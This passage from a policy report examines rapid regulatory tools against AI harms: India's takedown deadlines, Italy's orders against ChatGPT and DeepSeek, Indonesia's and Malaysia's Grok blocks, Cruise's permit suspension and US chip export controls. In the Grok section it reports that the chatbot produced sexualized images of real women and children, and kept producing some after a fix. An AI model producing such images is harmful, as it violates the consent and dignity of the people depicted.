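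The three-hour deadline applies to anything that officials order removed as unlawful, although news coverage presented the amendments as a measure against deepfakes. India's Supreme Court upheld the country's older blocking power in 2015 because it was limited to narrow grounds and had safeguards, such as written reasons and a chance for the speaker to be heard. The newer orders rest on a different provision. Sinha (2026) argues in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that the government has built a parallel system without those safeguards, in which federal and state agencies, including the police, can send orders. From March to July 2026, these agencies flagged links to about 298,000 items for removal, and state governments flagged over 82% of them, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026).

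Under the amendments, a single official removal order also requires large platforms to search automatically for exact copies of the content (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*) and block them. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months.

Meta attributes the 130-fold rise to exact copies, not to more orders. The rise doesn't measure error, because the hundredth copy of a fraudulent advert does as much harm as the first. The government says most removals in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. However, Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that the Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian digital-rights group, found that most of the content removed after this year's Gen Z protests was political.

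Some of the removals were plainly mistaken. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party has sued the government and Meta over posts that Meta blocked between 29 September and 23 November, including birthday greetings and wedding invitations. According to the petition, the posts' only common feature was the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. Meta later restored some of them. An official may have ordered the removal of a post containing a particular photograph, and the software then blocked every harmless post with the same picture. Instagram also restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October, and removed the legal news site LiveLaw's videos about Supreme Court hearings.

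Even if Meta's software were wrong only 1% of the time, it would have blocked about 54,000 harmless items in six months. And if the original order is a mistake, the software repeats the mistake for every copy.

People whose posts are removed often can't find out why. The rules don't require anyone to tell them about a removal order, although a High Court held in October that natural justice requires such notice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Surya and Usmani describe an Instagram user whose video about women's political representation disappeared with no clear reason and no way to appeal. The Delhi High Court will next hear the Congress case on 18 January 2027, 332 days after the three-hour rule took effect.

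Meta has faced pressure at least once for removing too much. Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026) reported that after Meta briefly took down a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a parliamentary committee warned that the company could lose its safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologized. An ordinary user can't put comparable pressure on a platform over a wrongful removal.

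### How often platforms remove the wrong thing

The best-known evidence comes from copyright. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of about 1,800 requests from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's web search over six months in 2013. Of the sampled requests, 4.2% targeted material that didn't match the work they were meant to protect, and another 28.4% raised other questions about validity, such as whether the use might be lawful. In a separate sample of about 1,700 requests to Google's image search, 70% were questionable, although one person had sent more than half of them.

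These figures count flawed requests, which a platform can refuse, so they don't measure wrongful removals. But in interviews for the same study, some platforms said that they removed material when unsure because they feared liability, and that posters rarely sent counter-notices. The Take It Down Act creates the same pressure to remove material and has no counter-notice process. However, a victim asking a platform to remove an intimate image has less reason to exaggerate than a company sending millions of automated copyright claims.

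*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) found the opposite error. Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the others in over three weeks. The test was small and covered one platform, but the images were similar and only the type of complaint differed. This suggests that X acted when a law could make it pay for not acting. Apparently nobody has repeated the test since the 48-hour duty began.

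European evidence on over-removal is harder to interpret. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, recorded which ones disappeared, and had lawyers assess whether those were legal. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the sample (*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, 2024). These percentages aren't error rates either, because platforms and page owners may delete legal comments for being spam or abuse, and commenters delete their own.

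The EU's public database of removals can show how much platforms remove, but not how much lawful speech they remove because of legal deadlines. Platforms must submit their reasons for each decision, but Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues found in *Automated Transparency* (2024) that almost all the entries cited the platform's own terms rather than the law.

### What a shorter deadline costs

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 removal requests, of which 700 correctly identify unlawful posts and 300 are mistaken or malicious requests to remove lawful ones. Each post gets 100 views an hour, and the platform always acts just before the deadline. Its staff remove all the unlawful posts whether they have 48 hours or three. With 48 hours, they check carefully and wrongly remove 10% of the lawful posts. With three hours, they remove almost anything doubtful, including 60% of the lawful posts.

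| | 48 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Views of unlawful items after notice | 3,360,000 | 210,000 |
| Lawful posts removed | 30 | 180 |

The shorter deadline prevents 3.15 million views and causes 150 more wrongful removals, which is 21,000 views prevented for each additional wrongful removal. That seems worthwhile for intimate images.

Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 requests are valid, because officials are using the system against their critics. With the same staff, deadlines and error rates, the shorter deadline prevents 450,000 views and wrongly removes 450 more posts. That is 1,000 views prevented for each additional wrongful removal, one twenty-first of the earlier figure. This hypothetical example shows why a deadline that suits intimate images may be a bad one for political posts.

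The example also makes both deadlines look more effective than they would be in practice, because real posts tend to get most of their views early and the deadline starts running only when somebody complains. If an image gets nine-tenths of its views on the first day and the victim finds it on the second, even instant removal prevents at most a tenth of the views. The victim may still care a great deal about that tenth, since it could include views by an employer or a classmate.

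### Why the model stays the same

A takedown removes an output, but the model that produced it can make another within seconds. Platforms usually find copies by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from each file. A newly generated image has a different fingerprint even if it shows the same person in the same way, so the victim may have to complain again. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, and while his conviction may deter others, it didn't remove any of the models.

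Platforms also try to reduce the supply of tools for making harmful content, with limited success. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 344,000 adverts for nudify apps between November 2025 and January 2026, and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies. However, its staff still handled adverts one at a time, and the apps remained available elsewhere.

Some governments have restricted the AI tools themselves. A few countries blocked xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualized images, and Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology. xAI sued to stop the Minnesota law in July 2026. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but called the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A rule about a particular image, which a court can look at, is easier to write than a rule about software that also has lawful uses.

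The most serious dangers from frontier models usually don't involve content that could be taken down. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack gets the answer in a private conversation and has no reason to report it. India's provisions on AI-generated content also largely exclude text. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, notes that written answers and computer code may not be covered unless they create a false document or electronic record.

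## Suspend a service under existing law

Removing items one at a time does little when the harm comes from how a service works, so some regulators have suspended the whole service. Regulators in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia did this under data-protection and communications laws that predate chatbots. California suspended a driverless-car company's permits.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, learned of it from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, ten days after the bug, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

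The power came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which applies in every member state. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing personal data, including a ban. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so in practice a ban on processing shuts down the service.

The Garante's four-member board normally takes such decisions. Under the authority's internal rules, its president can act alone when there is no time to convene the board, but the measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next possible meeting and within 30 days. The president signed the order, and the board ratified it on 8 April.

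Garante Privacy (2023) gave four main grounds:

- OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to the people whose data it had collected.
- It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI didn't check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13.

The list does not include the bug, and all four problems on it dated from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, 120 days earlier. It is hard to see what had made them urgent except newspaper coverage of the service. The best defence of the Garante is that ChatGPT was spreading very quickly, so each week of delay exposed more children to it.

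The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. Under Italian law, ignoring such an order is punishable by three months to two years in prison, and the company also risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself on 31 March, so the Garante didn't have to block a website. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company told the authority that it was willing to cooperate immediately. ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts* reported that OpenAI also refunded customers who had bought subscriptions in March.

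The Garante had already taken this step against Replika, a companion chatbot, on 2 February 2023, after journalists described their tests of the app (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023).

### What OpenAI had to change

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its executives spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April the board set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven. It had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models, and give people in Italy tools to object to the use of their data and to correct or erase false information about themselves. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and make everyone connecting from Italy pass an age gate. The last two conditions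 were an information campaign, due by 15 May, and a plan for proper age verification, due by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after 28 days. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI had extended the new information to all European users and some of it to people outside Europe. The Garante had only suspended its order and could have revived it.

The ban was probably short because the conditions were modest. None of them required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model, and the age gate relied on whatever age the user typed in. If the Garante had insisted on removing Italians' personal data from the trained model, which nobody knew how to do reliably, ChatGPT might have been unavailable in Italy for years.

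### The fine and its annulment

The inquiry continued after ChatGPT came back. On 2 November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 bug and had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data.

Rome's ordinary court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one member state answers to that state's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no recognized EU office in March 2023, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought formal charges, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary.

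The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. Other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

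The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The full reasons, signed five days after the hearing, deal only with jurisdiction. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but it was written the day after the hearing, before the reasons were signed.

The case did not concern the emergency order. The judgment also mentions an exception in Article 66, which lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures for up to three months when it must act urgently to protect people's rights. Italy could therefore probably suspend ChatGPT again, but Ireland would normally have to finish the case.

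### What the ban cost programmers

The ban began suddenly and affected one country, so economists could compare Italy with its neighbours. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University used data from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code that records the time of every action. They measured how much Italians' activity changed after the ban and subtracted the change among similar people elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected every country equally, such as the approach of Easter.

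Kreitmeir and Raschky have published two versions of their study with very different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure is based on a narrow measure of output, the chance that a user published a release (a finished version of a program) on a given day. That chance averaged only 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organization, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

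Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their first version, which reported a 50% loss, with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. The new version studies more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and covers the four working days before and after the ban. They found no significant change in overall output, although Italians closed fewer issues, which are requests to fix or improve a program. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their edits. They suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing novices down, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

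A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), again found a loss, with Italian developers' productivity falling 8.7% just after the ban. The three estimates use different measures and samples, so they don't cancel each other out. Together they suggest the average short-run loss was small, but they can't show what a permanent ban would do.

Some Italians got around the ban. In the 2023 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Workers whose employers forbid such tools were less able to get around the ban. Because of this evasion, the studies understate how much programmers would have lost with no access at all.

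### What the ban cost companies

The largest estimate of harm comes from the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 other European companies of similar size, profitability and industry. They compared companies in industries where ChatGPT could do more of the work, such as information and professional services, with the rest. The exposed Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse during the ban than the comparison implied.

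That is a lot for the temporary loss of a four-month-old chatbot. The Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly, which could mean some companies gained while others lost. In a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed companies fell 1.5% behind the rest in the first three days and 5.5% behind by the end, so most of the gap opened after OpenAI had begun negotiating ChatGPT's return. The gap didn't close in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Bertomeu and his co-authors think investors may have begun to worry about Italian regulation in general. If so, the ban did cost these companies something, but the 9% doesn't measure the value of four weeks of ChatGPT.

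The published article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also has a different emphasis. Its abstract reports that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, made fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and were less accurate. It doesn't mention the fall in exposed companies' shares.

In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), Bertomeu complained that the Garante had acted without consulting the people affected or any elected official, and he concluded from the data that regulators should always weigh costs and benefits first. His point has some force in this case, because the problems were four months old and the Garante could have sent OpenAI its list of conditions before cutting anyone off. But a consultation requirement would make an emergency power useless in an emergency. Nobody has put a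 value on the privacy protections that Italians gained, so the studies cover only the costs.

### DeepSeek

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, matched much more expensive American ones. According to Garante Privacy (2026), people had downloaded the chatbot millions of times within a few days. On 28 January the authority asked the two companies behind it what data they collected, where they stored it and on what legal basis, and gave them 20 days to reply. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

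This was slightly quicker than the ChatGPT order, counted from R1's release, but the Garante had much less leverage. OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back and had reason to fear fines across Europe. DeepSeek had no European office, and the Garante could do little to a company that refused to recognize its authority. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order.

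R1 is also an open-weight model, so Italians could run it themselves or use it through an American or European company that hosted it. Data handled in these ways never reaches DeepSeek, so this didn't undermine the order. But the order would have achieved almost nothing if the danger had been something the model could do, such as writing malicious software.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

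Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January 2026, about two weeks after the images began to spread. It used a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep out prohibited content. Malaysia followed on Sunday. Its communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI, Grok's developer, on 3 and 8 January, and judged that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. The Philippines also blocked Grok within the week.

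European regulators moved more slowly, although they have stronger penalties. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom has to ask a court to block a service. It later said that it couldn't investigate images made with the separate Grok app because of how the Act treats chatbots. The European Commission told X on 8 January to preserve its documents and opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, after Malaysia had blocked Grok and restored it.

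xAI changed the product before either investigation could conclude. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying customers, which the British government called insulting to victims. On 14 January X said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying customers too. It is hard to say which pressure worked. The blocks came four days earlier, but so had Ofcom's inquiries and a great deal of bad publicity, and California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day. The fix was also incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the change and still sometimes got sexualized images, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

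Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both after X promised further safeguards. The blocks had been weak. Malaysians could get past theirs with a VPN or a change to their internet settings, and reportedly could still use Grok through X. Blocking all of X would have closed the route through X, but would also have cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

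### Cruise's driverless permits

Regulators have broader grounds to act when a company needs their permission to operate. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the state's utilities commission. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

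The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days later, with immediate effect. Under its rules, it didn't have to prove that Cruise had broken a traffic law. It could suspend the permits if it judged the cars unsafe for the public or if the company had misrepresented safety information, and it cited both grounds. Cruise had taken about three years to get its permits.

The DMV spent much of the 22 days finding out what had happened. It said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met on 3 October, and that it received the full video ten days later. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV had acted faster in August, when the facts were clearer. A day after a Cruise car collided with a fire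 engine, it asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed at once.

The order covered only California, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars throughout the United States. Cruise never resumed the service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Its rival Waymo kept running under its own permits, so passengers in San Francisco still had driverless taxis.

### What a national order can reach

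| Order | Clock starts | Takes effect | Response time | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Bug, 20 March 2023 | 31 March | 11 days | 28 days |
| California, Cruise | Crash, 2 October 2023 | 24 October | 22 days | Driverless service never resumed |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Release of R1, 20 January 2025 | 30 January | 10 days | No lifting known |
| Indonesia, Grok | Images spread, late December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About 2 weeks | 22 days |
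| Malaysia, Grok | Images spread, late December 2025 | 11 January 2026 | About 2 weeks | 12 days |

In every case, a regulator used a power it already had against one service, without public consultation, and the company or the internet providers could comply by switching something off. The same four features seemed likely to explain the speed in the robocall case.

A suspension order directly affects a service in one territory. Any effect elsewhere depends on the company, as when OpenAI extended some of its new privacy information outside Europe or Cruise parked its cars in Texas and Arizona. The order does not change the model itself, and OpenAI kept ChatGPT running in the rest of the world throughout the Italian ban.

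The law behind the order also limits what the regulator can demand. The Garante could demand privacy notices because it enforces a privacy law. If a chatbot were very good at breaking into computer networks, the Garante might find a privacy violation that justified suspending it, but the company could get the service back by fixing that violation without making the model any worse at hacking. The US government faced a similar mismatch in June 2026, when it used export controls to deal with a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

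A local ban also gives little protection when the harm crosses borders. Blocking Grok in Malaysia at least made it harder for Malaysians to make fake images of their classmates, but blocking a hacking tool in Italy would not protect an Italian hospital from an attacker abroad. It would also take the tool away from the people defending the hospital.

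## Restrict exports of chips and software

Governments use export controls to restrict what people abroad may buy. American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models and make much of the software used to design chips. The US Commerce Department can tell one of those companies today that it needs permission to keep selling to China.

### When a sale needs a licence

Three departments share most US export licensing, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) explains. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. Four facts decide whether a sale needs a licence:

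- Item: BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a code. Advanced AI chips are 3A090.
- Destination: BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China.
- Customer: companies on the Entity List need a licence for goods that others can buy freely.
- Use: some uses, such as weapons programmes and certain supercomputers, require a licence for goods that would otherwise need none.

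The controls follow the goods. A Malaysian company that resells American chips to China needs a licence for that sale too.

BIS sends licence applications to the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which can object. A licence requirement works like a ban if BIS refuses every application or leaves it unanswered, though it is not a ban in law.

### The 2018 Act

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, exempts export controls from notice and comment and from the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. It also exempts them from the provisions companies normally use to challenge an agency in court (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*), although a company can still argue that a control is unconstitutional.

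The exemption is older than the 2018 Act, but in the earlier law, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress said it intended BIS to propose controls and take comments first wherever practicable. The Act dropped that general request. It requires the president to tell two congressional committees in advance about any proposed change to the regulations and to explain the reasons, but the committees can't veto the change.

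### Four quick tools

| Tool | Who signs | Whom BIS consults | Whom BIS tells | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A senior BIS official | Nobody, formally | The company | BIS withdraws or replaces it |
| Interim final rule | The head of BIS or an assistant secretary | Usually other agencies | Two committees beforehand, then the public | BIS amends or rescinds it |
| 0Y521 classification | The head of BIS or an assistant secretary | Defense and State, which must agree | The public | It lapses after a year unless BIS renews it or lists the item permanently |
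| Interim control on emerging technology | Depends on whether BIS uses a letter or a rule | Several departments, and the public at an earlier stage | The company or the public | BIS replaces it with a permanent rule or drops it |

An is-informed letter gets its name from the regulations, under which an exporter needs a licence once BIS has informed it of an unacceptable risk that its goods will reach a forbidden use or user. An official can inform the exporter by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that these letters don't need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licences do, according to S&P Global (2026). He was defending the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic in June. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly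 making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

An interim final rule becomes binding before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes public comments on it, and BIS may not consider those comments for a long time. When BIS extended the suspension of a September 2025 rule in November 2026, it acknowledged in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that it still hadn't considered the public's comments on that rule.

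BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for items that no existing code covers but that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that matter to its foreign policy. The "Y" is a placeholder for the type of item, so software becomes 0D521. BIS can renew the classification twice, for a year each time, if the United States has asked other countries to control the item too. Any further renewal requires the head of BIS to decide that it serves national security or foreign policy. Of the four tools, only 0Y521 has an automatic end date.

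The 2018 Act also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. Once it has identified one, BIS can impose an interim control immediately, for example by telling a single company that it needs a licence. But identifying a technology is slow because it requires public comment. BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including AI, in November 2018, and has since controlled only narrow items, such as, in August 2022, software for designing an advanced type of transistor.

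### Software for reading satellite images, 2020

On 6 January 2020 BIS used 0Y521 to control exports of AI software that analyses satellite images. The rule covered only software that let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, train a neural network on them, and then find the same kind of object in other images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS accepted comments until March.

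The legal lag was close to zero, but the response time can't be calculated because BIS named no event that prompted the rule. The control was also easy to avoid, since a product that lacked even one of the listed features didn't need a licence. BIS renewed the control in January 2021, which suggests that a year wasn't long enough to agree on a permanent one with other countries.

### The 2022 letters and the October rule

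On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia wrote in a filing that the requirement was "effective immediately", as quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. Nvidia's rival AMD also faced new restrictions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). The public learned of this on 31 August only because US securities law requires listed companies to disclose important news. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022).

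The government had to correct the letter within days because the new requirement also covered transfers for the H100, which Nvidia was still developing partly in China. By 1 September officials had authorized the development work and let Nvidia keep shipping through its Hong Kong facility for a year.

BIS released a general rule on 7 October, 42 days after the letter, and the rule's chip provisions took effect on 21 October, 56 days after the letter. The letter had covered named products from two companies while officials wrote a definition that would cover products from any company.

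Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell outside the definition. It was soon selling China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections between chips, which needed no licence. BIS took a year to close this gap. Its next rule, released on 17 October 2023, was due to take effect after a month, which would have given buyers time to rush their orders. On 23 October the government told Nvidia by letter that the licence requirement already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips, which cut the delay for those chips from about a month to six days.

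### The H20 chip, 2025

Nvidia then built the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. The rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which for AI chips is roughly the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Exporters needed a license for a chip of its size if its TPP was 2,400 or more.

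But the H20 was better at running finished models than that number suggests, because this work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes the requirement as covering the H20 and any chip that matches its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. AMD's MI308 also needed a licence, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

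Members of Congress had been calling for limits on the H20 since DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January. The response came 79 days after that release.

The costs to chipmakers are unusually well documented. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and purchase commitments, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. AMD estimated its charge at about $800 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive told investors the stock could not be "sold or repurposed". The company later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

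On 14 July, 96 days after the notice, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Lutnick said the decision was part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers need for motors and many weapons. The government issued the first licences in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but they never published a regulation requiring it. The 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application, so the arrangement's legal basis was doubtful.

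The licences hardly revived the trade. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under them because the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying American chips. That was around 2% of what Nvidia had been unable to ship in a single quarter. A licence for the more powerful H200 followed in February 2026, but three months later Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

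Officials gave the risk of Chinese supercomputers as the reason for the April letter, then four months later allowed the sales in return for magnets and a share of the revenue. It is hard to tell whether the letter cost Nvidia billions over a small risk or the government accepted a serious risk to get a deal.

### Chip-design software, 2025

Engineers need electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the billions of transistors in a modern chip. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market along with Siemens, whose EDA business is based in the US. On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence it needed a licence to supply such software to China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, withdrew its financial forecasts and stopped sales in China.

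The letters came 11 and 17 days after the US and China announced a truce in their tariff war, while American officials were accusing China of holding back rare earths. On 2 July, after the two governments settled the terms of a wider deal, BIS rescinded the letters with immediate effect. The correction time was 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

The few weeks of restrictions did some lasting damage. In September Synopsys reported disappointing sales of its ready-made chip designs, and its shares fell by about a third in a day. The company blamed the restrictions, which had disrupted new projects in China, as well as problems at a large customer and some of its own decisions. The restrictions also gave Chinese customers a strong new reason to switch to domestic software.

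### The Affiliates Rule, 2025

A company on the Entity List could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September 2025, BIS closed this gap with an interim final rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule applied to every exporter immediately and required them to work out who owned their customers.

China announced broad controls on rare earths on 9 October. The US and Chinese presidents met in South Korea at the end of the month, and China agreed to suspend those controls, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. In the deal announced on 1 November, the US committed to suspending the Affiliates Rule (International Trade Insights, 2025). It did so on 10 November, after the rule had been in force for 42 days.

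The suspended rule would return automatically after a year unless BIS acted (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS extended the suspension days before it was due to end, but only until 10 January 2027. On 9 November 2026, China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American companies and organizations by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Each government is keeping its controls ready in case the other breaks the truce.

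### A rule that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule was also an interim final rule and had the same legal exemptions. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, in its last week, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

The AI Diffusion Rule was far more ambitious than the other measures. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, countries under arms embargoes, such as China, could buy none, and most other countries faced caps that could rise if buyers met security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

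Chip companies, foreign governments and several Republican senators opposed the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, 673 days after publication. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied. The rescission also deleted the control code for model weights, five months after the government restricted Anthropic's models by letter.

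| Measure | In force | Lifted, suspended or replaced | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-image software | 6 January 2020 | Renewed in January 2021 | Over a year |
| Letter on Nvidia's A100 and H100 | 26 August 2022 | Rule on chips, 21 October 2022 | 56 days |
| Letter on Nvidia's H20 | 9 April 2025 | First licences, August 2025 | About 4 months |
| Letter to Synopsys | 29 May 2025 | 2 July 2025 | 34 days |
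| Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 42 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced | 19 November 2026 | Not applicable |

The exemption from notice and comment therefore doesn't guarantee a quick result. Each letter required a few companies to stop shipping named products, which they could do overnight. The Diffusion Rule required dozens of governments and the whole data-centre industry to change their plans, and the four months before compliance gave its opponents time to win over a new administration. The Affiliates Rule also applied to everyone, but it had no such delay, so it took effect before political intervention.

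### Controls as bargaining chips

In 2025 the government relaxed three controls within about four months, each time as part of a bargain with China. BIS never announced that the danger that prompted any of them had passed. The short correction times mostly reflect how much China was willing to offer, though such speed usually suggests that an authority noticed a mistake.

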